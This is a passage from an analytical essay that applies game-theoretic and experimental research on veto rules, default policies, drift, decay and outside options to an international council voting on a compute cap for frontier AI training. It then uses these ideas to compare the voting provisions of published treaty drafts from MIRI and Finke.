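The voting rule affects how strong the motive is. In the council of seven, under simple majority, the middle state can approve an increase this year and reverse it next year, so it has no reason to hold back. Under a five-vote rule, one state decides on increases and another on reductions, so each has to worry that the other will block a reversal. Under unanimity, the two decisive states are further apart, so they disagree more often and defend their positions harder. A stricter voting rule therefore slows change both by requiring more consent and by making the decisive members less willing to give it.

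A treaty might favour caution by letting a majority lower the cap while requiring unanimity to raise it. Dziuda and Loeper give a three-player example in which such a rule backfires. Translated into caps, the high cap is in force 69 percent of the time under simple majority. The lopsided rule would reduce this to 55 percent if members ignored the future. When members look ahead, the share rises to more than 99.9 percent, because the member whose vote could lower a high cap knows that any single state could then block raising it again. These figures are long-run averages for one set of assumed numbers, and a council that started with a low cap might keep it for a very long time. Still, the example shows that a rule that makes tightening easy may not lead to tighter limits.

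Dziuda and Loeper recommend breaking the link between today's vote and tomorrow's default, for example with a sunset clause. On the council, an increase could last for one year, after which the cap would return to 25 unless all three states renewed it. Only the increase would expire, so there would always be a cap. A could then take its $2 billion this year and refuse to renew if the tests looked bad. However, developers might hesitate to build data centres for a higher cap that could fall back within months.

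A default that moves with each agreement can make bargaining less harsh. In Pei (2025), *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, two players divide a sum in every period and can pay a small cost to commit publicly to a demand. Incompatible demands destroy that period's sum. When the players can't control the default split, those who commit always demand everything. When the last split becomes the next default, patient players can end up demanding half each in almost every period. Pei proves that this outcome is possible, but doesn't show that players would reach it.

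### What a lower cap cannot undo

In Dziuda and Loeper's model, this year's policy has no effect on what the players want next year, and reversing it restores the old situation completely. Neither is true of a cap on training. A training run that finishes under a higher cap produces a model that people can copy. Lowering the cap stops the next run of that size but leaves the existing model in place. If the developer has published that model, or a thief has taken it, no council can recall it. Nor can a council undo what engineers learned from the run, some of which they may be able to apply in smaller runs.

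This weakens the sunset clause. In the yes or no example, A could lose $6 billion if the evidence turned bad. Suppose the increase expires after a year, but the model it allowed remains in use and accounts for $5 billion of that loss. A would then face an even chance of losing $5 billion, or $2.5 billion on average. That exceeds the $2 billion it would gain, so A would vote no even though the cap was certain to come back down. If only $3 billion of the loss remained, the average would be $1.5 billion and A would vote yes. With these numbers, A would accept an increase with a sunset clause only if lowering the cap again undid at least a third of the harm.

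Secure storage could therefore affect the vote. A state that feared the results of a large run might accept it if the developer had to keep the model in secure storage, and not release it or use it widely, until the council had reviewed the tests. That would make the run closer to reversible.

Irreversibility may also make C less resistant to reductions. C's companies could keep selling the models they had already trained, so they would lose less from a temporary return to a lower cap than if they had to give those models up. But A would also gain less from the reduction, because the models it worried about would still exist.

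### Learning by running the experiment

The analysis so far assumes that evidence arrives whether or not the council changes the cap. But some of the risks of a larger model may become clear only after someone trains it. Raising the cap is then an experiment that affects the council's own members, and the council has to decide whether to run it.

*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) models a group that chooses at every moment between a safe option, which pays everyone the same, and a risky one, which suits some members and not others. Members learn whether the risky option suits them only while the group is using it. Strulovici has in mind reforms such as opening a country to trade, where nobody knows beforehand which industries will do well.

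Two fears discourage the group from trying the risky option. A member may find that the option is bad for them while a majority finds it good and imposes it permanently, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Or a member may find that the option is good for them while the others vote to stop, which he calls winner frustration. Someone deciding alone faces neither danger. Strulovici proves that when members' results are independent, a group is never more willing to experiment than a person deciding alone.

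A small example shows how much depends on the rule for continuing. Three states consider a trial of larger training runs. Each is equally likely to be a winner, which gains $1 billion if the larger runs continue, or a loser, which loses $4 billion. The trial costs nothing and immediately reveals which states are winners. All eight combinations of winners and losers are equally likely.

| Rule after the trial | Combinations in which larger runs continue | Average result for each state |
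|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to continue | 1 of 8 | gain of $0.125 billion |
| A majority decides | 4 of 8 | loss of $0.125 billion |
| All three must agree to stop | 7 of 8 | loss of $1 billion |

Under majority rule, a given state is a winner in three of the four combinations in which the runs continue and a loser in the fourth. Three-eighths of $1 billion minus one-eighth of $4 billion is a small expected loss, so no state wants the trial, although a state deciding alone would run it. If continuing takes unanimity, no state can be forced to continue at a loss, and all three vote for the trial. If stopping takes unanimity, a single winner can keep the runs going, so every state expects a large loss from the trial.

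The last row describes the ordinary unanimity council, where a new cap stays until everyone agrees to change it. A member can veto an increase it dislikes, but if it accepts an increase that turns out badly, any other member can veto the reversal. The council will therefore probably reject trial increases that it would accept if they ended by default.

Requiring unanimity to continue also has a drawback, because it can stop runs that would benefit the group as a whole. If losers lost only $0.5 billion, two winners and a loser would together gain $1.5 billion from carrying on, yet the loser would stop the runs. Strulovici shows that no fixed voting rule is best in every case. In the main version of his model, where only good news can arrive and a long wait without it is discouraging, the best rule requires only a few votes to continue a new trial, then raises that number on a schedule the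 members fix at the start.

It is unclear whether that advice suits AI, because the more important news about scale-up may be bad. Strulovici also considers a version in which the risky option brings steady benefits but sometimes causes a catastrophe for members it doesn't suit. Each month without a catastrophe makes unharmed members more confident, so they stop only after something goes wrong. Members may at first be too reluctant to start, for fear of the loser trap. Once some have been hurt, the rest may carry on longer than is best for the group. A council could likewise stand still for a long time, jump to a higher cap and then respond too slowly to the first accidents.

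Two features of AI fit the model badly. First, members' results would not be independent. If the danger is that people lose control of an AI system, all the states are likely to suffer together. Strulovici finds that members whose results are correlated have less reason to fear being outvoted, and so experiment more. The fear of the loser trap applies better to questions such as which country's companies or armed forces gain an advantage. Second, the results could be permanent. A group in the model can always return to the safe option, and Strulovici leaves irreversible experiments to later research, giving greenhouse gases as the example. His analysis applies even less to a catastrophe that left no council to vote again.

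The theory has also had mixed support in laboratory experiments. *Collective experimentation*, a study based on a simplified version of the model, compared simple majority voting with the theoretically best rule, which forbids votes partway through a trial. The groups using simple majority did better, which is a reason not to design a council's voting rule from these models alone.

### A veto holder's gradual gains

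Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, tested how repeated votes work when one member has a veto. He formed 480 committees of three from 96 students at the University of California, San Diego. In each round, a committee divided 60 tokens, worth $2. A proposal needed the votes of the veto holder and at least one other member. If it failed, the last agreed division applied again. The computer set the first division at random and picked one member's proposal each round.

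After every round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The chance of another round was 50 percent in half of the sessions and 75 percent in the other half. Students in the 75 percent sessions had more reason to think about later rounds, so Nunnari calls their committees patient.

The veto holder's average share rose round after round, but more slowly in the patient committees. Once a veto holder had at least two-thirds of the tokens, the chance of falling below that share was only 2 or 3 percent a round. These results fit Nunnari's theory, in which the veto holder eventually gets nearly everything.

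The veto holder gained tokens by changing partners. In patient committees, the veto holder typically proposed taking 15 tokens from the richer of the other two members, keeping eight and giving seven to the poorer one, whose vote was enough to pass the proposal. That partner could lose tokens in a later round. According to the theory, a partner who looks ahead asks for more in return, because a richer veto holder will be harder to bargain with next time, and this makes each step smaller.

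The experiment is good evidence that repeated votes can produce a series of small steps even when nobody's preferences change. But the mechanism requires something to divide, and a cap is the same for every state. C cannot take part of B's cap and give it to A, and B could veto the attempt anyway. The result would apply more directly to a council that divided a fixed total of computing power among its members by majority vote, with one member holding a veto. In that case, Nunnari's theory suggests limiting who can write proposals, because a veto holder that can never propose doesn't increase its share in the equilibria he considers most plausible. He did not test this in the laboratory.

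Some committees also kept the existing division when the theory predicted they would change it. A roughly equal division among all three members should have broken down at once, but it survived from one round to the next 80 percent of the time in patient committees and 55 percent of the time in the others. The students may have cared about fairness, but that alone would not explain why the patient committees were so much more stable. It seems more likely that members who expected to meet again feared what might follow the first departure from an equal division.

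### Interest rates and international agendas

The committees that set interest rates are a useful comparison because they vote repeatedly on a single number while economic conditions change, and each decision stands until they make a new one. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2005), in *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee*, looked at decisions until March 2005 by the United States Federal Reserve (from 1987) and by the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada (from the late 1990s). By far the most common decision at all four was to leave the rate unchanged.

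They explain this with a model in which a chair proposes rates and one other member can refuse them. In round numbers, suppose that in some conditions the chair wants a rate of 4 percent and the other member wants 2, while in others both want 3. The two now agree on 3, but they may well disagree at the next meeting. In a two-meeting version of the model, with chances roughly based on voting records at the Bank of England and the second meeting counting for half as much as the first, the chair and the other member leave any rate between 2.8 and 3.2 unchanged. At 3.2, for instance, the chair won't propose the small cut that both would like, because a lower rate would be a worse starting point for the chair in a later dispute. If the rate were 4, the chair would cut it only to 3.2.

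Only large changes in conditions therefore have an effect. This is Dziuda and Loeper's motive on a continuous scale, and it supports a standstill broken by occasional moves. The moves are usually small, often a quarter of a percentage point, and several in the same direction tend to follow one another, much as in the five-year example. Central banks have other reasons to move slowly, such as not wanting to surprise financial markets, so the histograms of their decisions cannot show how much of the delay comes from voting.

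*Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) fitted four models of decision-making to the interest rate changes of five central banks. In these models, either the chair decides alone, the chair controls the agenda, the middle member decides, or a change needs a supermajority. The supermajority model fitted best at all five banks, even though a simple majority is formally enough at most of them. Members seem to look for wide agreement before they act, which creates informal vetoes. *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2020) reports that the chair's proposal always passes, yet no chair has been able to move far from the middle member's view.

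Central bankers share a legal duty and can reverse a mistake six weeks later. States on an AI council would have neither advantage, so their standstills would probably last longer.

*Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2018) found that the policy agendas of international organisations change little for long periods and then occasionally change a great deal, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium. One common explanation is that demanding decision rules delay a response until the pressure for it is very strong, and the response is then large. The five-year example follows this pattern when all the evidence arrives in one report and the cap jumps from 25 to 27.

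This is the most direct support for sudden jumps, but it concerns agendas, the mix of subjects that an organisation deals with. An agenda can change because of a war or a financial crisis, without any state giving up a veto over a particular rule. The whaling moratorium is a closer comparison because it is a single numerical limit, adopted in one vote and unchanged since.

An event that moved every government at once, such as a serious accident or a convincing demonstration of safety, could make an AI council's cap jump too. An increase would be easier than a reduction, because after several years of rising caps, A is usually close to wanting a further increase, while C is far from wanting a reduction.

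## Changes that come without a vote

A fixed cap on computation permits more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could stay in a treaty for ten years without a vote, and the models trained under it would be far more capable at the end than at the start. The whaling moratorium does not loosen in this way, because commercial catch limits of zero allow the same catch today as they did in 1986.

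### Drift

Political scientists call this *drift*. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, defines it as a change in a policy's operation or effect without a significant change in its structure. He argued that American social programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced because jobs and families had changed while the programmes had not. Many scholars had considered the programmes stable because opponents had repealed so little of them.

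Drift can be unintended, but opponents of a policy can also use it to weaken the policy without winning a vote. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits that exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time. Employers then rushed to set up such plans, which let them escape regulation and stop sharing medical risks with other firms. After that they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

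Hacker expects drift where a rule is hard to change formally (citing Tsebelis's work on veto players) and where officials have little freedom to reinterpret it. A numerical cap that only a unanimous council can change meets both conditions. A vaguer treaty might give officials more freedom. For example, if a secretariat could decide which operations count towards the cap, it could tighten the pause by counting the later stages of training or loosen it by leaving them out.

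### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. After two years it has halved three times, so a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken eight times as much computation when the pause began. We can call the amount that would have been needed at the start the *effective cap*. It rises by about 0.45 steps a year, where a step is again a factor of ten, even though the written cap doesn't change.

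Published estimates of efficiency gains differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of three to sixty times.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Rise in the effective cap after two years | Time to rise tenfold |
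|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.3 years |
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 8 times | 2.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 7 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts growth in computation for the largest training runs at about five times a year, or 0.7 steps. If better methods add another 0.45 steps a year, freezing the cap removes only about three-fifths of total growth. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that even a limit below what developers commonly use would not pause AI, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and expect models trained at that level to become more capable over time, which is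 one reason their draft also restricts research into algorithms.

These rates come from years when computation was growing quickly, and a pause might slow them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and began to balance a model's size better against the amount of text it learns from. Both changes save proportionally more computation in larger training runs. Part of what looks like steady invention may therefore result from larger runs, which a cap would stop.

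The effective cap would probably still rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of computation and finds that later ones are more capable. But the developers of those models could learn from other people's larger runs, which a worldwide cap would prevent. Nobody has observed algorithmic progress under a binding cap, so the eight-month figure is best treated as an illustration.

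### A veto over tightening

In the council of three, a cap of 25 lies between A's ideal point (24.5) and C's (27), so no change can get all three votes. Suppose the states judge the cap by its effective level, because they care about what developers can achieve under it.

| Years after the vote | Cap on paper | Effective cap | States that want a lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25.0 | A |
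| 1 | 25 | 25.5 | A |
| 2 | 25 | 25.9 | A and B |
| 3 | 25 | 26.4 | A and B |
| 4 | 25 | 26.8 | A and B |
| 5 | 25 | 27.3 | A, B and C |

C vetoes every reduction for more than four years, because each year brings the effective cap closer to the level C prefers. In the fifth year the effective cap passes 27, and C agrees to a cut. If A writes the proposal, it can lower the effective cap to about 26.7, still more than fifty times what the council approved. Drift therefore has the same effect as a treaty schedule of rising caps, without anyone negotiating it.

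A can veto any increase in the treaty's cap, but the cap can still lose its effect because C can veto tightening it. To keep the effective cap at 25, the council would have to cut the written cap by about 65 percent every year, with C's consent each time.

If two votes were enough to lower the cap, A and B could act in the second year. Dziuda and Loeper's warning about such lopsided rules still applies, since members may refuse to lower the cap if any one state can later block raising it. But drift makes this less of a concern, because better methods gradually undo the effect of a cut.

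Drift also makes an increase harder to approve. When the cap is 24, A would like a threefold increase, but drift will produce one in about thirteen months without a vote. If A looks ahead, it has little reason to raise the cap now, because A will soon want to lower the cap and C will object.

The treaty could instead lower the cap automatically, as some countries raise pensions automatically with inflation. C would then need A's consent to stop the reductions. The right rate is hard to choose. A schedule that assumed a 2.8-fold yearly improvement would let the effective cap rise about 21-fold a year if the true figure were 60-fold, and would tighten it by about 30 percent a year if the true figure were twofold. Some published drafts let a technical body adjust the cap in an emergency (see the next section). A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce because, as *The Closing Window* points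 out, dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors.

### When every member wants a repair

Some changes make a rule worse for everyone. Callander and Martin (2017), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, call this *decay* and distinguish it from *drift*. An example of drift is inflation eroding a minimum wage. Employers gain what workers lose, so they can't agree to restore it. An example of decay is the spread of cars through American cities in the early twentieth century. The old traffic rules led to thousands of deaths, and everyone agreed they had to change. The new rules favoured drivers over pedestrians because drivers had more political power.

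An AI treaty would probably become outdated too. Its inspection rules might cover chips that companies no longer use, so honest developers would fill in pointless forms while inspectors missed the important training runs. All three states would want better rules, and whoever wrote them could add a demand to the new text.

In Callander and Martin's model, one player proposes policies and the other accepts or rejects them. A policy has a position, on which the players disagree, and a quality, which both want to be high. Quality falls steadily until they pass a new policy. When proposing one, the first player offers to restore quality and moves the position towards its own ideal point, but only as far as the other player will accept.

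Suppose the cap is at A's ideal of 24.5 and C writes the proposals. Assume also that algorithms do not improve, to keep decay separate from drift. A's loss from a higher cap grows with the square of the distance, so A loses 1 unit if the cap is one step too high and 4 if it is two steps too high. A also loses 1 unit from another year with outdated inspection rules. In the first year, C offers new rules together with a cap of 25.5, and A accepts because it would lose just as much by vetoing the package. A year later the rules are out of date again, so A will accept a total loss of 2, which means a cap √2 steps above its ideal, or about 25.9. After *t* years the cap is at 24.5 + √*t*, until it reaches C's ideal of 27 in the seventh year.

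Without decay, the cap would have stayed at 24.5, because that is exactly what A wants. A can't prevent the change by planning ahead, either. It could threaten to veto every package until C dropped its demand, but C knows that the rules would keep decaying until A preferred even a cap of 27 with working inspections to leaving them as they were. Callander and Martin show that when the players dislike extremes, both would do better with one permanent compromise. But the proposer can't credibly promise to stop there, because the next round of decay will give it the same advantage again.

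This result depends on C keeping the right to propose. If that right passed to A, later repairs would bring the cap back down. In the model, A and C also notice the decay at the same time. If A's inspectors notice it first, C has to guess how badly A wants new rules. C will sometimes ask for too much, A will refuse, and the rules will stay broken. Refusals are most likely when the damage is small, so slow decay accumulates, while A and C respond quickly to a sudden failure.

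Decay therefore ends gridlock, while drift strengthens it. Better algorithms would cause drift as long as C gained from a higher effective cap. Once the effective cap passed 27, further progress would hurt all three states and the council would act, as in year five of the table.

### New governments, accidents and evidence

Ideal points can also move, but many such changes don't affect the council's decisions. If the cap is 25 and we ignore drift and decay, an election that moves C's ideal point from 27 to 26 leaves the cap where it is, because A was the state blocking an increase. If an election instead moves A's ideal point from 24.5 to 25.5, C can get the cap raised to 26, a tenfold increase. This increase can be permanent even if A's bolder government lasts only one term, because C will veto a reversal when A's cautious party returns to power and seeks one.

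An expected election can give states reason to delay a change to the cap or to hurry it. Suppose the cap is 24, A's cautious government is about to lose office, and its successor will have an ideal point of 25.5. C could get 25 now and 26 after the election. If it waits, the new government will accept 27, which is as close to its ideal point as 24 is. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, find that an agenda setter holds back in this way when the future proposer and the future veto player are likely to agree about reform. A's outgoing government, by contrast, may offer a cap of 25 before the election, even though it likes 25 no better than 24, to prevent a jump to 27.

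An accident can make a reduction possible only if it frightens C, whose veto blocked one in the example of yearly votes. New evidence can also block a change that the council was ready to make. If the cap is 24 and a test result makes A want 24 instead of 24.5, while the same result reassures C, A will veto an increase that it would have accepted a month earlier.

Elections alone may not move an AI council much. Callander and Martin report that American elections have usually shifted the range of stable policies only slightly, and that these shifts do not correlate with how much Congress legislates. But members of Congress have fairly settled views on taxes and pensions, while Finke expects governments to revise their assessment of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views in most other fields. An AI council might therefore see larger shifts than Congress does.

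### What a state can do without the council

When the council reaches no decision, a cap of 24 may legally stay in force, but the actual result also depends on whether states comply. If C can ignore the cap and train larger models, the others must compare each proposal with what C would do, and keeping the cap of 24 may no longer be possible.

*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) models this problem for the United Nations. A superpower wants the Security Council to approve something that another permanent member would normally veto. If the superpower can act anyway, alone or with an ally, the other member may prefer an agreement that at least restrains the superpower. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation. Voeten shows that such an outside option can produce agreements that would otherwise be vetoed, though usually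 not the one the superpower likes best.

On the AI council, suppose C would train at its ideal of 27 if it acted alone, but would lose trade, chips and goodwill that it values as much as one step of the cap. Acting alone is then as good for C as a cap of 26, so C will refuse any lower cap. Suppose also that A and B care about the largest run anywhere, since an accident could harm them wherever it happened, and so prefer a cap of 26 to C training at 27. If A writes the proposal, the cap rises from 24 to 26. If C could not act alone, A could have held the new cap to 24.5.

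The more C would lose by leaving, the lower the cap it will accept. If C would lose the equivalent of two steps by leaving, A can keep it in the agreement with a cap of 25. If C would lose more than three steps, it would rather accept a cap of 24 than leave, so its threat to leave is not credible. C has the same veto in each case, so the treaty's list of veto players is a poor guide to how much influence C has.

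The other states may not know how much C would lose by leaving. Suppose A thinks the loss is either one step or four. An offer of 26 is safe. An offer of 24.5 gives A exactly what it wants if C is bluffing, but leads to runs at 27 if C is serious. A does better on average by offering 24.5 unless it thinks C is at least 60 percent likely to be serious. If A offers 24.5 and C is serious, C leaves, and all three states end up worse off than with a cap of 26.1. Voeten likewise finds that doubt about whether the outside option is credible can lead to unilateral action that every state would rather have avoided.

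Cautious states may have outside options too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced Scher and colleagues' draft, notes that one Dutch company makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all AI processors. A government that controlled such a supplier could discourage C from leaving by threatening to cut off supplies. A cutoff would take effect slowly, since C could keep using the chips it already had.

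Outside options can also change while the treaty stays the same. Better algorithms let a country do more with a small stock of chips, which makes leaving easier. Progress in countries outside the treaty also matters, because members may fear that a less cautious rival will overtake them. The MIRI team thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage in computing power. Finke considers a faster route, in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to train at the cap. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member could decide before the next annual meeting that the pause no longer served it well.

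### An experiment with unequal fallbacks

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, tested how unequal fallbacks affect bargaining. The game resembled Miller and Vanberg's earlier ones. Groups of three students, this time in Bilbao, voted on how to divide 100 tokens. After each failed vote there was a one in three chance that the talks would end and each student would receive a fixed number of tokens. In some games all three would receive 20. In others they would receive 0, 20 and 40, or 0, 0 and 60. Everyone knew these amounts, and in every game the group could gain 40 tokens by agreeing. The 240 students played thirty games each, half of them under unanimity and half under majority rule.

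When fallbacks were equal, 46 percent of first proposals passed under unanimity and 77 percent under majority rule. Unequal fallbacks made agreement rarer under unanimity but not under majority rule.

| Tokens if talks end | First proposals passed, unanimity | Average earnings, unanimity | First proposals passed, majority | Average earnings, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20 and 40 | 30% | 12.5, 27.0 and 44.2 | 78% | 32.5, 32.4 and 30.4 |
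| 0, 0 and 60 | 38% | 12.3, 12.3 and 58.7 | 79% | 33.1, 33.1 and 28.5 |

In theory, players under unanimity should agree at once and share the 40 extra tokens equally, so that a player with a fallback of 60 gets about 73. That player actually averaged 58.7, slightly less than the 60 it would have received if the talks had ended. The other players offered it only 51 on average, and when it proposed keeping close to 73 for itself, someone almost always refused. Players with a fallback of zero may have refused such proposals because they found them unfair, even though they lost a lot by doing so.

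A strong outside option therefore helped its owner under unanimity, as it helps C in Voeten's kind of bargain, but it also made deadlock more common. The evidence on deadlock is weaker, because Miller and colleagues find a significant drop in agreement when they combine the two unequal conditions, but not when they compare the 0, 0 and 60 condition alone with the equal one. Real states can't see one another's fallbacks, so they would probably gain more than these students by seeming tough.

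Under majority rule, the player with the best fallback had to be offered the most to agree, so the other two usually left that player out. An outvoted student had to accept the result, even when it was worth less than half of the fallback. Majority voting is less useful for dealing with a powerful state, because a state can leave if it is outvoted. If leaving would set C back one step, A and B could outvote it and set the cap at 25, but C would then train at 27 anyway.

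## Vetoes and defaults in published proposals for limiting frontier AI

Published plans for limiting frontier AI usually describe what developers may not do in much more detail than how governments would change the rules later. A few include a voting rule, and different voting rules can lead to very different results even when the cap is the same. Two treaty drafts set a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but either the United States or China could keep the cap there indefinitely under one draft, while a majority of fifteen states could raise it within days under the other.

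### Two states that must agree

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so existing rules would stay in force unless both states agreed to change them. A technical body under a Director-General would draw up changes to the cap, and either state could veto its decisions. Amendments to the treaty would also need both states' consent, and the agreement would have no end date. Other countries that joined would have to follow these decisions but could only make recommendations.

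Suppose both governments sign because they want a cap of 24, and one of them then prefers 26 after an election. The unanimity core now runs from 24 to 26, and the cautious government can keep the cap at 24 indefinitely. Scher and colleagues consider this resistance to short-term pressure a strength of the draft.

The same rule makes the cap hard to tighten. Suppose researchers find a training method that gets ten times as much out of each operation, so the effective cap rises from 24 to 25. The Director-General can use an emergency power to lower the written cap to 23 at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both states approve it. The bolder government, which wants 26, prefers an effective cap of 25 to one of 24, so it refuses, and the written cap returns to 24. A developer would then have to wait only a month to use the new method in a large run.

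Each state can also veto parts of the enforcement. A member can request a challenge inspection, which is a search of a suspected site at short notice, but the Council must approve it by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead by default unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The November draft partly makes up for this by having both governments use their own intelligence services to check compliance, and neither can veto the other's checks.

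The two states must also agree on the budget and on the Director-General, who serves for four years. The draft has no fallback if they can't agree on a successor, and without a Director-General nobody could use the emergency power. A government that wanted a higher cap might hold up the budget or the appointment until the other gave way, much as C, in the earlier example of outdated inspection rules, got a higher cap each time it agreed to repair them.

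### Unclear rules for an ordinary change

The November draft does not make clear whether an ordinary change to the cap needs both states' approval or takes effect unless one of them vetoes it. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes. Article IV lets it "modify" the cap by the process in Article III, and Article XIV lets it change definitions subject to the Council's veto.

Both readings lead to the same cap if each government is willing to state its position. They differ when a government would accept a change but doesn't want to vote for it, as may have happened with European ministers and genetically modified soybeans. An American president might tolerate a lower cap chosen by experts but not want to approve it in public. If silence counted as consent, the lower cap would stand, and so would an increase that neither government wanted to defend at home.

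MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, supports the second reading. In it, the technical body updates the cap when needed, and Council members can veto its decisions. But on that reading an emergency change is harder to keep in force than an ordinary one, because only the emergency one needs both states' approval after thirty days. The drafters may have wanted more control over decisions that one official makes in a hurry, or they may not have noticed the mismatch.

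The draft also sets no deadline for a veto. If a state could veto a change years after it took effect, it could safely accept an increase as a trial, because it could cancel the increase alone. But developers would have little reason to build data centres for a cap that either government could withdraw at any time. Article III does not stop the Director-General from reimposing the same emergency cut on the thirty-first day. It is also unclear whether one state could veto an emergency cut within the thirty days. If it could, the emergency power would be of little use.

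### Approving training runs one at a time

The November draft contains another veto, for runs below the cap, and this one can only make the limit stricter. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site before it can start. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes, and the draft doesn't limit the reasons for a refusal.

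In the example of the new training method, the cautious government couldn't keep the written cap at 10²³ FLOP, but it could get the same result by telling its inspectors to refuse every larger run. In practice, either government could hold all member countries to 10²² FLOP, and the other couldn't overrule it. Runs of that size are small. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete one in about a week. A well-funded university laboratory may own that many.

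The theory therefore predicts that the written cap will stay at 24, while the working limit below it will follow the more cautious government from month to month. The working limit can also rise easily, because a government that approves one run can still refuse the next. It need not withhold approval for fear that the other government will block a return to stricter limits, which is the fear that produced gridlock in Dziuda and Loeper's model.

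If the cautious government refuses its rival's training run, the rival may retaliate by refusing its next one. Each might then approve runs it mildly dislikes in exchange for approvals it wants. This would be easier than the earlier trade of export controls for a vote on the cap, because each side could approve runs one at a time and stop if the other cheated.

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the opposite default for individual runs. An international agency reviews runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days. The agency can extend the review as often as it likes by giving notice. An understaffed agency would therefore let runs through by missing the deadline, whereas a dispute over inspectors' visas could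 stop all runs under the November draft.

### A majority of fifteen

The earlier draft also gives the vote on the cap to different states. Its council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten countries elected for two-year terms. Each has one vote and none has a veto. The agency's secretariat proposes a new cap. If the members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to adopt it.

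Under majority rule, the median member determines the cap, and half of the elected seats come up for election each year. Suppose nine members want a cap of 10^24 and six want 10^26. If five of the nine lose their seats to countries that want 10^26, the higher cap has eleven votes. The council can then raise the cap a hundredfold, even though no government has changed its position. A later election could lower it again just as quickly. The council would also need only a majority to tighten the cap in response to a new training method.

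The weakness of this rule is that the United States and China could lose by thirteen votes to two. A majority can outvote a powerful state but can't keep it in the agreement, as the earlier example of C's outside option showed. Scher and colleagues wanted the November draft to reflect the distribution of power over AI. They also argue that an agreement is more flexible when fewer parties have to approve changes. By the absorption rule, excluding members adds flexibility only if those members would have widened the range of preferences.

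The earlier draft is much stricter about changing the treaty itself. Two-thirds of the council must approve exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, and Article XIV requires every party to accept an amendment. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so governments that are indifferent or slow to reply don't hold it up. A simple majority could therefore move the cap, but any one country could block a change to the voting rule, as Poland and Spain did in the European Union.

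### An agreement that ends unless its members act

Finke (2026) starts from a cap like the one in the November draft but recommends the opposite default. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, for a total of 33 parties. They would set up a new organisation with five years to propose the conditions under which the cap will rise. If the parties can't agree on its proposal by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

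A government that wants to keep the pause can refuse every change under MIRI's November draft, but under Finke's plan, refusing every proposal ends the pause. The party that would mind a lapse least therefore decides how strict the conditions can be, as C did when the cap of 24 was about to lapse to 28. The organisation writes the proposal, so it has some of the power that Oregon's school superintendents had. If every party dreaded a lapse, the organisation could get almost any conditions accepted.

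Finke normally expects all the parties to agree. If each of the 33 independently had a 5 percent chance of wanting the agreement to lapse, the chance that at least one did would be 82 percent. But most of these vetoes would be weak. If Luxembourg refused to renew the agreement, the other 32 could sign a new one without it. A refusal by the United States or China would probably end the pause. Finke also suggests naming a smaller group of parties whose consent would be enough.

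Finke warns that if developers expect the agreement to lapse on a known date, they can spend the remaining time preparing to scale up. They might order chips and build data centres, so training runs could grow very quickly once the cap was gone. The reversion point would then depend partly on what companies did during the pause. A government that hoped for a lapse could encourage these preparations.

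If the parties do accept the organisation's conditions, the cap can rise without another vote once the organisation finds that developers and governments have met them. The power to hold up an increase then passes to anyone who can prevent a condition from being met. Finke's example is a condition that no serious AI incidents occur. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Such a condition might never be met even without sabotage of this kind, since one database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Another possible condition is the creation of a joint global AI project. If the project needed a particular state to take part, that state could keep the cap down by staying out.

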